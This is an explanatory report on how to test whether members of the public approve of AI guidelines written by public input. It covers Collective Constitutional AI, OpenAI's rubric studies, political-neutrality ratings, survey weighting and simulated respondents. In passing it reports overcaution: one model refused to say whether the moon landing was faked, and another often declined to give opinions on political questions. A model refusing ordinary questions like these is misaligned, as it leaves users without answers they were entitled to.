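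Recent work by Chooi and colleagues also relies on simulated raters. They tested their search for common-ground statements on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. Language models wrote such statements well, but did much worse when the team had not properly adapted the models to the population. With real people, a model may be wrong about the population without anyone noticing, especially if a similar model also supplies the ratings.

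*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares generated statements with the press releases of six Swiss parties on 12 proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The raters are software agents that stand in for lawmakers, built from legislative records for 2003 to 2023. Because those records end before the votes, the agents could miss later changes in the lawmakers' views that a survey of the lawmakers could detect.

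## Have new respondents rated the model's own answers?

People who use a chatbot read its answers and seldom look at its guidelines. Several studies have asked new people to rate chatbot answers, but as of early December 2026, no published study appears to have combined such ratings with a model shown to follow guidelines written by the public, fairly chosen prompts, and a baseline for comparison.

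### The complete test

A complete test would have four parts:

- A public input process produces the guidelines.
- A model follows those guidelines, and someone checks that it does.
- The organisers choose the prompts by a rule they set before seeing any answers.
- A fresh sample rates the model's answers beside those of a baseline, without knowing which is which.

The 2023 policy on medical advice would be a good one to test first. The organisers could give the policy to a model and compare it with the same model following its maker's own guidelines. They could draw 200 medical questions from real conversations, have both versions answer each one, and ask 1,000 new people which answer they prefer. If people chose the answers written under the policy 60% of the time, that would be good evidence that people who had no hand in the policy think it improves the chatbot.

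The test needs a baseline because any modern chatbot can write clear, polite answers that people like. It also needs a check that the model followed the guidelines, because low ratings could come from poor guidelines or from the model not following good ones.

It is hard to check whether a model follows a particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) used 50 test cases, each with a principle, a user's question, an answer that followed the principle and one that didn't. Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, picked the right answer 90% of the time. But it picked the same answer 77% of the time when given a principle written for a different question. The paper explains that most of the principles also applied to the other questions, but a model could still score well for following a principle just by writing answers that are good in general.

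The guidelines may also leave the right answer open. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a country such as Denmark to write and revise a constitution for a national language model. Where disagreement persists, the constitution would mark a provision as contested and print the minority's wording next to the majority's. A model could then describe both positions, follow the majority's wording by default, or hand the question to a human. Raters might like one of these responses and dislike another, so a test's organisers would have to decide beforehand which one counts as following the constitution. So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tested their process only on simulated citizens, to see whether hostile participants could corrupt the text. The constitution stayed stable with half of the citizens acting in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned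 citizens held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. The simulation produced no model answers for anyone to rate.

### Who rated the Collective Constitutional AI model?

Huang and colleagues came closest to having the right pair of models. They trained one on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. Any consistent difference between the two models' answers should therefore come from the constitutions.

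They never showed the answers to a new representative sample. The raters were US workers from Surge AI, a company that supplies people to label data for AI developers. Each rater talked to two models at once and chose the better reply at every turn, and there were 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Huang and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. With a gap of d points, the higher-rated model should win a share of comparisons equal to

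1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For helpfulness, the public model scored 6 and the standard model 8, so raters would pick the standard model 50.3% of the time. On the second measure, the public model scored 0 and the standard model 22, so raters would pick the standard model about 53% of the time. This difference was only just statistically significant. Huang and colleagues call the second measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model the raters found safer.

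The near-tie is weak evidence about whether the public's principles worked, because the raters judged general helpfulness and harmlessness, which both constitutions promote. They had no particular reason to test for objectivity or for accessibility for people with disabilities, which the public's constitution emphasized more.

Huang and colleagues did find differences between the models when two team members read both constitutions and wrote prompts likely to bring out the contrast. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model's answer fits the public's emphasis on evidence, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often the model followed its principles, and the team says it had no direct measure of that.

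An automatic test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans from across the political spectrum. The public model's answers resembled every group's slightly less than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, probably because of the principles on impartiality. If they are right, doing what the public wants can make a model's answers less like the public's, which makes it hard for a test like this to replace asking people.

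### Language models as judges

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used GPT-5.2 instead of people to rank several models' answers. Each question was linked to one of the 75 clauses of the same public constitution, which served as the marking criteria. A model trained on the preferences of a panel chosen by sortition, a lottery that balances the panel's make-up, came first under all five methods of combining the rankings. The untrained base model came last. However, none of these models was trained on the constitution itself.

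The Apertus team similarly used a language model to score answers. Swiss residents had rated the charter's articles, but Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was given the charter's full text and scored the answers from 1 to 9. To test this judge, Hernández-Cano and colleagues took a good answer and had Qwen3-32B make it worse step by step, treating the number of steps as the true score. The test therefore measured how well the model detected faults it had introduced itself. Swiss readers might notice other faults, such as praising consensus at length without getting to the point.

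Bell and colleagues trained a model on each of the two constitutions their participants had compared. The two models did about equally well on standard benchmarks. The researchers read the answers themselves and found that the model trained on the more popular constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. Participants saw only the principles, although it would have been natural to ask them which model's answers they preferred. In the mental-health trial by Konya and colleagues, experts, not the public, judged the 65 test answers.

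### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

In its August 2025 study, OpenAI asked people about answers, but the guidelines were the company's own. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. All of them had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

OpenAI chose prompts for which reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, it generated three answers to reflect different realistic opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers, explained their ranking, and rated a list of criteria that a good answer might meet. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

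The company then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Model Spec and ranks the same four answers. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure means that people's rankings usually matched GPT-5's reading of the Model Spec, not that 80% of people approve of the Spec or of ChatGPT's answers. Some agreement would occur by chance, and if OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random ranking would match people 50% of the time. GPT-5 had already been trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have agreed with people nearly as often without reading the Spec. OpenAI reports no comparison with GPT-5 ranking answers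 without the Spec, which would have shown how much of the agreement came from it.

OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. In an automated process, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings. It measured the improvement on those same rankings, with no held-out data. In the other process, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether people's written explanations supported the changes. The researcher noticed some things the automated process missed. For example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation.

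Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy and practical limits. One change they adopted concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, the old text allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new text allows content written for a broad or unspecified audience on any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them.

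OpenAI turned down two other requests, at least for now. Many participants wanted the assistant to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and many supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company rejected the first because it could be used to target individuals on a large scale, and postponed the second until it had done more research and product work.

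There is a case for such caution, because participants ranked answers to single prompts. An advertisement aimed at one voter looks harmless, and they had no reason to consider the effect of a million such advertisements. OpenAI similarly argues that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on the chatbot. But because of this caution, the revised Spec combines what participants wanted with what the company would accept, and a new survey would have to test that combination.

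OpenAI did not ask new respondents to rate answers written under the revised Spec. The participants it did survey were a fresh sample for the original Spec, which they had no part in writing.

### Rubrics written for particular prompts

OpenAI researchers went back to many of the same people, but for a different purpose. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the criteria from the original study to build rubrics, which list what a good answer should do or avoid. Each participant had rated six criteria for a prompt on a scale from −10 (for things the answer should avoid) to 10. Participants could also add their own criteria, which no one else saw or rated.

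Language models removed unclear, irrelevant or contradictory criteria, leaving about 15,000 for 986 prompts. The full rubrics contain all of these, an average of 15 per prompt, including some that conflict with each other. For a question on the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the Islamic context. For the core rubrics, a language model and human reviewers merged similar criteria and removed conflicts, keeping up to four highly rated criteria per prompt.

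To score an answer with the full rubric, the researchers add up the value of every item it satisfies. An item's value is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

If 16 people give an item an average rating of 8, its value is 8 × 2 = 16. An item that one person wrote and rated 10 has a value of 10. If 16 people give a third item an average of −5, its value is −10. An answer that satisfies the first and third items scores 16 − 10 = 6 out of a possible 26, or 0.23. With the core rubric, the score is the share of items that the answer satisfies.

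### Did the rubrics predict what other people wanted?

For the follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries who had seen neither the prompts nor the rubrics. For each of 140 prompts, people ranked the answer that the original participants had liked best and two rewritten versions of it. A language model wrote one version by adding up to three rubric items, one at a time. It wrote the other in the same number of steps, revising only for general helpfulness and clarity.

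When two answers had different scores, both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. If the rubrics had fitted their writers too closely, they should have predicted the returning group's preferences noticeably better. This is one of the few direct tests of that problem for answers, and the result is encouraging.

A success rate of 60% is still modest, although no score can predict everyone's choice when people disagree. Hitzig and colleagues also compared the scores with the combined ranking of all raters, and the two agreed on about 75% of pairs. These figures are consistent with each other. Suppose that people typically split 70 to 30 over a pair of answers. A score that sides with the majority three-quarters of the time would then predict

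0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

of individual choices. Even a score that always sided with the majority would predict only 70%. The scores were also more reliable when they were far apart. When two answers had nearly the same score, people's choices were close to a coin toss.

This study includes more of the complete test than any other work by OpenAI. Members of the public supplied the criteria, a model wrote answers to meet them, and new people ranked those answers against a sensible baseline. Hitzig and colleagues reported how well the scores predicted people's rankings, but not how often people preferred the rubric-guided version to the generally improved one. The 60% figure cannot replace that result because it also includes comparisons with the original answer, and people may have ranked both rewritten versions above the original simply because they were clearer.

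Each rubric also covers only one prompt, whereas a company can apply a guideline on medical advice to new questions. The follow-up involved new people and new answers but reused the original study's prompts, so it could not show whether the participants' wishes carry over to other questions.

Some of the core rubrics would be awkward to follow even for their own prompts. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the rubric, the answer should avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which is a moral opinion. In the published scores, a GPT-5 answer is marked as meeting both items, but the answer leaves a blank for the parent to fill in the family's belief and never states that the relationships are equally legitimate. A parent and a gay reader might both have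 scored it differently.

### Approval from opposing political sides

In the largest of these studies, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans each rated four answers to political questions, one on each of four issues. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements. Five were about the answer, including "This AI response is fair", and two were about whether they would trust and use the model. Participants did not know which model had written an answer or what instructions the model had received.

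Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that reaches maximum equal approval. People on each side of an issue give every possible answer an average approval score, s₁ for one side and s₂ for the other. The definition first discards any answer if another would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap,

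|s₁ − s₂|

Suppose that four answers to a question about gun control receive these pairs of scores, one for each side: 0.80 and 0.50; 0.68 and 0.66; 0.60 and 0.60; and 0.45 and 0.78. The answer with two scores of 0.60 is balanced, but it is eliminated because both sides prefer the one with 0.68 and 0.66. Of the remaining three, the answer with 0.68 and 0.66 has the smallest gap between its scores, so it counts as neutral.

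Without the frontier, a useless answer that everybody disliked equally would be perfectly neutral. Even with the frontier, the rule can put equality ahead of large gains. It would choose an answer that scores 0.55 with both sides over one that scores 0.54 with one side and 0.80 with the other, even though the second answer raises one side's score by 0.25 and lowers the other's by only 0.01.

The study covered 20 issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. For each issue, the team adapted ten prompts from Reddit posts, two at each of five levels from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered every prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer in favour, an answer against, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The table shows the average scores on the statement "I approve of this AI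 response" and the number of issues on which each type of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Type of answer | More conservative side | More liberal side | Most neutral on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 issues |
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 issues |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 issues |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 issues |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 issues |
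| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 issues |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 issues |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 issues |

The balanced answers did well with both sides. On average, people scored them only about 0.06 lower than answers that took their own side. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The usual answers of every model except Grok scored higher with liberals, although the lean varied by issue.

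These scores are averages on a scale where "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so a score of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of people approved. For the balanced answers, 42% of people averaged "agree" or higher across all seven statements, only 4% averaged "disagree" or lower, and the rest fell in between. These figures cannot be compared with support for the 2023 policies, which came from a vote on rules with different response options.

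The averages also hide some failures. On abortion, the balanced answers scored 26 points lower with conservatives than answers that took the conservative side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' scores fell by 14 points. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who objected to seeing the other side's case at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

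Only about 19 people, from both sides combined, rated each answer, because 7,434 people rated four answers each and there were 1,600 answers. The results for an issue are more reliable because they pool ten prompts, which gives each type of answer about 186 raters. These pooled results show that a certain way of answering tends to please both sides, but not which individual answers do.

This study did not use public guidelines. The researchers decided what a balanced answer should look like, and the models' usual answers followed their companies' training. The study is indirectly connected to public input, because several principles in the constitution from Huang and colleagues call for balanced answers that show all sides. The high scores for balanced answers suggest that people across the political divide could welcome a model that applied those principles well. However, the model that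 Huang and colleagues trained often declined to give an opinion on political questions, and Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may please neither side. Only a survey with that model's answers could show how people would receive them.

### How the choice of prompts changes the result

A chatbot's approval rate is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts the organisers include. Suppose people approve of 90% of a model's answers to everyday questions and 50% of its answers to contested ones. The same model would then have an overall approval rate of 82% if a fifth of the prompts were contested, and 66% if three-fifths were.

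The choice of prompts can also determine which of two models scores higher. If people approve of 80% of a rival's everyday answers and 70% of its contested ones, the rival's overall approval is 78% with the first set of prompts, four points lower than the original model's, and 74% with the second set, eight points higher.

In the data from Stray and colleagues, people gave significantly lower scores to answers to politically charged prompts than to answers to neutral prompts on the same issues. Four-fifths of the study's prompts leaned towards one side by design, so if most real users ask about politics in neutral terms, the models' average approval in everyday use would probably be higher than the study found.

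Everyday prompts rarely test the guidelines people care about most. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for preferring one reply to another with what people said in general about how AI should behave. The reasons were mostly about direct and correct answers. Fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. People seldom had reason to mention them when comparing replies, partly because the models already behaved well in those respects. A survey built from ordinary conversations could therefore miss a model's failure to follow a guideline on suicide, because so few of the prompts mention suicide.

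Ordinary prompts can also make two sets of guidelines look equally good. Imagine that a public policy changes the answer to one prompt in ten, and that people prefer the new answer 70% of the time. On the other nine prompts the answers are equally good, and people choose at random. The policy's answers would then win

0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.52

or 52% of all comparisons. The organisers would need about 2,400 independent comparisons to measure that figure to within two points, and Huang and colleagues had 500 for each pair of models. A survey of only the affected prompts would show the policy winning 70% of the time, but would greatly exaggerate how much difference it makes to a typical user.

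*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses prompts written from the guidelines themselves. This method ensures that every clause is tested, but it limits the test to situations the guidelines mention. For example, the 2023 vaccine policy has no clause on what to do when a user states something false, so prompts written from its clauses might never include such a user.

A fair selection would probably need two sets of prompts, with results reported separately. One would be a random sample of real conversations on the topic, to show what users would notice. The other would contain rare but serious cases and questions on which people disagree, to show whether the guidelines work when they matter most. Some of the serious cases should come from people who did not help write the guidelines, since they are more likely to think of situations the guidelines don't cover.

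## How far does approval in a sample carry over to the public?

About 1,000 people took part in each final vote of 2023, and 100 people rated the abortion slates. Anyone who applies these results to a whole country assumes that other people would have answered in much the same way. That assumption can be wrong because the people picked happen to be unusually favourable, or because the recruitment method attracts the same kinds of people every time.

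### What a margin of error covers

A margin of error deals only with luck. If a share p of n randomly chosen people approve of something, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 75% of 1,000 people, this gives a margin of 2.7 points, so about 95 in every 100 random samples of that size would come that close to the true figure. For 84% of 100 people, as with the abortion slate, the margin is about 7 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 77% to 91%. The second margin is approximate because balanced matching makes each person's assigned statement depend on everyone else's ratings.

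The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for who the respondents are. A survey of a million visitors to AI trade fairs would have a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it could still overstate public approval in a country by 20 points.

### Correcting the vote on medical advice

Konya and colleagues asked their final voters how they felt about AI and compared the answers with a 2023 national survey by the Pew Research Center. For the medical policy, they also published the level of support in each group.

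| Attitude to AI | Support for the policy | Share of the sample | Share in Pew's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 87% | 31% | 10% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 78% | 43% | 36% |
| More concerned than excited | 54% | 26% | 52% |

The sample's own shares reproduce the published result:

0.31 × 87 + 0.43 × 78 + 0.26 × 54 ≈ 75

The correction puts Pew's shares in their place. These add up to only 98%, presumably because a few people gave no answer, and dividing by 0.98 makes up for that:

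(0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54) / 0.98 ≈ 66

The calculation lowers support by more than eight points, to about two-thirds, and raises outright opposition from 12% to 18%. Without the division, support comes to 65%, which is probably why Konya and colleagues warn that the true figure could be as much as ten points lower. Two-thirds is still a clear majority, but a company that required 70% support would adopt the policy based on the original figure and reject it based on the adjusted one.

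The correction also makes the result less precise, because it gives more than half of the total weight to about 260 concerned voters. The margin widens from 2.7 points to about 3.5. Professional pollsters accept the same loss of precision. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of 7.1 points for a group of 299 young women, although the formula above never produces more than 5.7 for 299 people. Weighting probably accounts for the difference.

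Konya and colleagues state that, for their estimate, they assume that Pew's figures are exactly right, that attitudes had not changed since Pew's survey, and that excitement about AI is the only trait that needs correcting.

Pew's figures are good but not perfect. Pew selects its panel members at random instead of letting people sign up, but many of those it invites never join. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the panel members selected for the survey answered it, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had dropped out. Verasight, which sells online surveys and so has an interest in the argument, cites 81 random-sample polls from the last two months before the 2020 US election, all of which overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. A similar error in Pew's figures would not change the correction much. If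 Pew had overstated the share of concerned people by seven points, and those people belonged in the middle group, corrected support would be 68% instead of 66%.

The assumption about excitement is harder to defend because it requires concerned people on Prolific to vote like concerned people everywhere. Someone who worries about AI and still signs up for a long session about AI assistants may be less hostile than someone who would never join one. If 44% of concerned people outside the panel supported the policy, instead of 54%, corrected support would be 61%.

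Asking people to choose between excitement and concern is also a crude way to measure what they think. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both.

The medical sample also differed from the country in education and religion. In the sample, 52% had stopped at high school, compared with 28% in the census, and 41% had no religion, compared with 24% nationally. Protestants made up 32% of the sample and 46% of the country. Less educated and non-religious people liked the policy less than others did, so correcting for either education or religion alone would raise support by about a point and a half, based on the published group figures. The skew in attitudes to AI has a much larger effect than these two differences, and in the opposite direction.

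Hispanic people made up 7% of the sample but 19% of the population, and the published figures can't be used to correct for this. The sample's 70 or so Hispanic voters were too few to form their own group, so they appear under "Other" with Asian and mixed-race voters. The policy's 70% bridging support therefore includes no separate figure for Hispanic people.

### New people from the same panel

A fresh sample can show that a text suits its first contributors better than it suits other members of the same panel. It cannot show that the text suits the whole panel better than it suits the public. The error in a survey result has two parts:

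(sample's figure − panel's figure) + (panel's figure − public's figure)

Recruiting new people from the same panel changes who is sampled, but not how the panel differs from the public. The 2023 trials show how stable that difference can be. In three final votes of about 1,000 people each, all recruited through Prolific, the share who were more excited than concerned about AI was 31%, 30% and 31%. The share with no religion was 41%, 40% and 39%, and the Hispanic share was 7% each time. Some people may have voted in more than one trial, but a panel with a steady skew would produce the same pattern with entirely new people. In the chatbot trial, Fish and colleagues also drew both of their samples from Prolific.

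Konya and colleagues balanced their samples, which came close to the country on age and party but not on education, religion or attitudes to AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the US public using Prolific's representative sampling, which matched participants on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. If Konya and colleagues used a similar scheme, that would explain why their samples matched the country on some traits and not others.

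People who do paid surveys online also tend to know AI well. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people on Prolific for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They found that 85% had used ChatGPT, and judged their sample unrepresentative in its familiarity with AI. Panel members may also choose studies whose subject appeals to them. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans with AI. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude to AI (an average score of 3.63) than those who said they probably wouldn't (3.13), and more of them were men. The study measured intentions, so the gap between people who actually join and those who don't could be different.

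On panels that anyone can join, some people also answer carelessly or under false identities to collect the payment. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that these respondents tend to give positive answers, which would inflate approval. The effect on an overall figure is usually small. If 4% of the voters on medical advice were bogus and all of them approved, the measured support of 75% would drop to 74% among real voters.

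Screening out bogus respondents is difficult. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three methods, and each slightly increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, so their false answers had been offsetting part of the error. But Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found that Prolific participants rarely used AI to complete studies. They surveyed 2,500 participants in July 2026, most of whom answered indirectly, through lists of statements, so that they did not have to admit to it outright.

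A vote by a randomly selected panel would be a much stronger test of public approval than a vote by another thousand people from Prolific. Such panels already answer questions on the same subject. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 members of its panel about using chatbots for health.

### Noise in the lowest group figure

Bridging support is the lowest of many uncertain figures, so chance tends to push it below the true minimum. If two groups have the same true level of support, there is about a three in four chance that at least one of them will come out below that level in a survey. With 19 such groups, it is close to certain.

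The effect depends on the size of the groups. In the vote on medical advice, they ranged from about 100 people with a non-Christian religion to about 660 white voters. Suppose that exactly 75% of every group in the country supported the policy. If the errors in the 19 figures were independent, the lowest figure would typically be about 70%, the bridging support that Konya and colleagues reported. So the 70% is not, on its own, evidence that any group liked the policy less than the others.

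The separate group figures are better evidence. Support was 80% among men and 70% among women, with nearly 500 people in each group, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The figure for women has a margin of error of about 4 points. Support among Black voters was also 70%, but with only about 150 of them in the sample, the margin is about 7 points, and their true support could well have been higher than women's or much lower.

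Comparing bridging support between surveys that use different groups is misleading, because splitting the same 1,000 people's answers into 40 groups will usually produce a lower minimum than splitting them into ten. To measure 75% support to within four points in a particular group, organisers would need about 450 people from it. For a smaller group, they would have to recruit extra members and then give each member less weight in the overall figure.

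### Which public?

Konya and colleagues aimed to represent the American public, but the large chatbots have users worldwide. They list a global sample as future work and acknowledge that their process reaches only people who are generally online and comfortable with technology. OpenAI's 2025 study reached 19 countries but averaged only 37 people per country outside the United States. If 75% of 37 people supported a policy, the margin of error would be 14 points.

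Even with better recruitment, researchers would still have to decide who should count as the public. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, considers three answers raised at a workshop she ran in Berkeley on public feedback about AI: the people who use a system, the people who take part in studies and polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem.

Users know the product, and their conversations show how they use it, but not why they asked a question or what happened afterwards. Users also tend to like AI more than other people do. Dai describes poll results in which Claude users were generally positive about AI and a representative sample of Americans was generally negative, so a vote among users alone would probably produce higher approval than a vote among the public. It would also leave out people who are affected by a chatbot but do not use it, such as a doctor whose patients arrive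 with its advice.

Dai doubts that paid participants are typical either. She writes that academic studies usually pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that those at the workshop could not tell how this affects who takes part. Konya and colleagues paid somewhat more. Dai still thinks polls are useful for rough judgments, but suggests trusting only the first digit of a percentage. By that standard, all three 2023 policies had 80% support, and the corrected figure for medical advice is 70%.

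People who volunteer reports are the least suitable group for estimating an approval rate, because people with complaints have more reason to write. However, they may describe problems that survey designers didn't think to ask about.

The choice of how to combine countries can change the result even if every survey is perfect. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in each of two countries, one with 200 million inhabitants and the other with 800 million. In the first, 75% of people support its guidelines, and in the second 55% do, with no difference between users and non-users. Support is then 65% if every user counts equally and 59% if every inhabitant does. If each country must approve the guidelines separately, the result depends on the lower figure, 55%. A company could avoid some of this difficulty by following different guidelines in different countries, as Beltoft and colleagues'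 proposal for a Danish constitution implies.

Another objection is to using samples at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on deliberation and random selection of participants, and should instead study lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. A thousand strangers who vote once and never meet again are not a public in this sense. Unlike a patients' association, they cannot organise if a company ignores their vote. This is a good reason not to treat an approval check as a substitute for democratic control, but a survey of strangers can still show whether people accept a text.

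### How long does an approval rate last?

General attitudes to AI in the United States have been fairly steady, but the difference between the parties has disappeared. In Pew's 2023 survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were, according to a Pew text reprinted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. The party figures from 2023 could therefore be out of date even if overall support for a policy has stayed the same.

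Chatbots have changed far more than attitudes have. The 2023 voters judged each rule with that year's chatbots in mind. Someone who supported the clause against diagnosis because chatbots made too many mistakes might oppose it for a more accurate chatbot, while someone who thought a human should be responsible for a diagnosis would have no reason to change their mind. The 2023 votes don't distinguish between these reasons, so nobody can work out from them how much support the clause would have today. Votes on aims, such as those on mental health in 2024, should last longer because they depend less on what the technology can do.

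The simplest remedy is to hold the vote again. When two surveys of 1,000 people each find support of around 75%, the margin of error for the difference between them is 3.8 points, so a smaller change could easily be chance. With 100 people in each survey and ratings around 84%, the margin is about 10 points. Using the same panel both times helps. If the panel overstates support by eight points in both years, subtracting one result from the other removes the error. A skewed panel can therefore measure a trend better than the level of support, as long as its make-up stays much the same. Repeating only the final vote would also cost less than the roughly $10,000 spent on recruitment for each full trial.

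### Can simulated people replace the fresh sample?

Language models can answer a survey in minutes and for very little money, which makes them an appealing substitute for human respondents. Pew tested this substitution in September 2026. In *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared high-quality poll results with the answers of digital twins, which are respondents simulated with a language model from the profiles of real people. The twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Another part of the study, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (2026), found that they tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

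These faults would be especially harmful in an approval check. Exaggerated differences between groups would distort bridging support, which depends entirely on the group with the lowest support. Near-universal answers would hide minorities such as the people who objected to any restriction on what an assistant may say. The twins were also least reliable for groups whose support was in question in 2023. Black voters were among the least favourable to the medical policy, and Republicans were the least favourable to the vaccine policy.

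Verasight has published figures for such errors. It sells surveys of real people, so it gains if simulations fail, but its results agree with Pew's. In its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The margin-of-error formula gives 1.4 points or less for 5,000 people. It fails here because every simulated respondent comes from the same model and shares its mistakes, much as a million visitors to trade fairs would share a liking for technology. For party groups, the errors were between 10 and 14 points.

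Models predict answers to familiar questions more easily. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites an earlier test in which estimates for common political questions came within four points of the overall answers, although the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. A new set of guidelines is unfamiliar because no earlier poll has asked about it. Elections are a fairer test of prediction, since the result does not exist when the model makes its estimate. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with polling averages in 14 races. The simulations' typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, not much larger than the averages' 6.4. But models can learn a great deal about how Americans vote from past elections, and there is no comparable record of what Americans think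 about rules for chatbots.

Small choices by the organisers can also change the results. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the same information about a respondent could shift overall results by ten points or more. They conclude that the errors are too large for practical use, and that accuracy is worse for rarer kinds of people. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins do not reliably predict what a given person thinks. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), they capture some of the relative differences between people but not specific individuals' judgments. Errors about individuals matter for a generated slate because each person's own rating determines which statement represents them.

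Simulation is more useful before the vote. The platform that Konya and colleagues used lets moderators test their questions in a simulated dialogue. A trial run could reveal a confusing clause before 1,000 people vote on it, and if the model made a mistake, the organisers would only do some unnecessary editing.

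## What besides representation could produce a high approval rate?

Even a perfectly drawn sample of real people could give a misleadingly high approval rate. Some respondents say yes out of habit. Others approve because a text is vague, because they like how it was produced, or because they haven't seen a better one. Organisers can test for each of these by changing one feature of the survey for a randomly chosen part of the sample.

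### A tendency to agree

Some people answer "yes" or "agree" whatever the question, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes it as more common among people who have less education or know less about the subject. Pew recommends letting respondents choose between two opposing statements instead of asking whether they agree with one.

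Researchers measure the habit of agreeing by showing a statement to half of the respondents and its opposite to the other half. In an American online survey, half the respondents read that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, and 80% of them agreed. The other half read that candidates need not accept it, and only 52% disagreed. Some of the 28-point gap may come from people who were unsure, or who took "need not" as a question about the law. The average gap in such experiments is smaller, at about 5 points on a carefully managed panel and 12 to 15 points on one with many careless or dishonest respondents.

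If the habit affects both versions equally, an approval rate is too high by half the gap. A gap of 5 to 15 points would lower the 75% support for the 2023 medical policy to between about 67% and 73%. The correction could be smaller, because most of these experiments concerned political claims that respondents knew little about, while the voters on the medical policy had just read about the subject.

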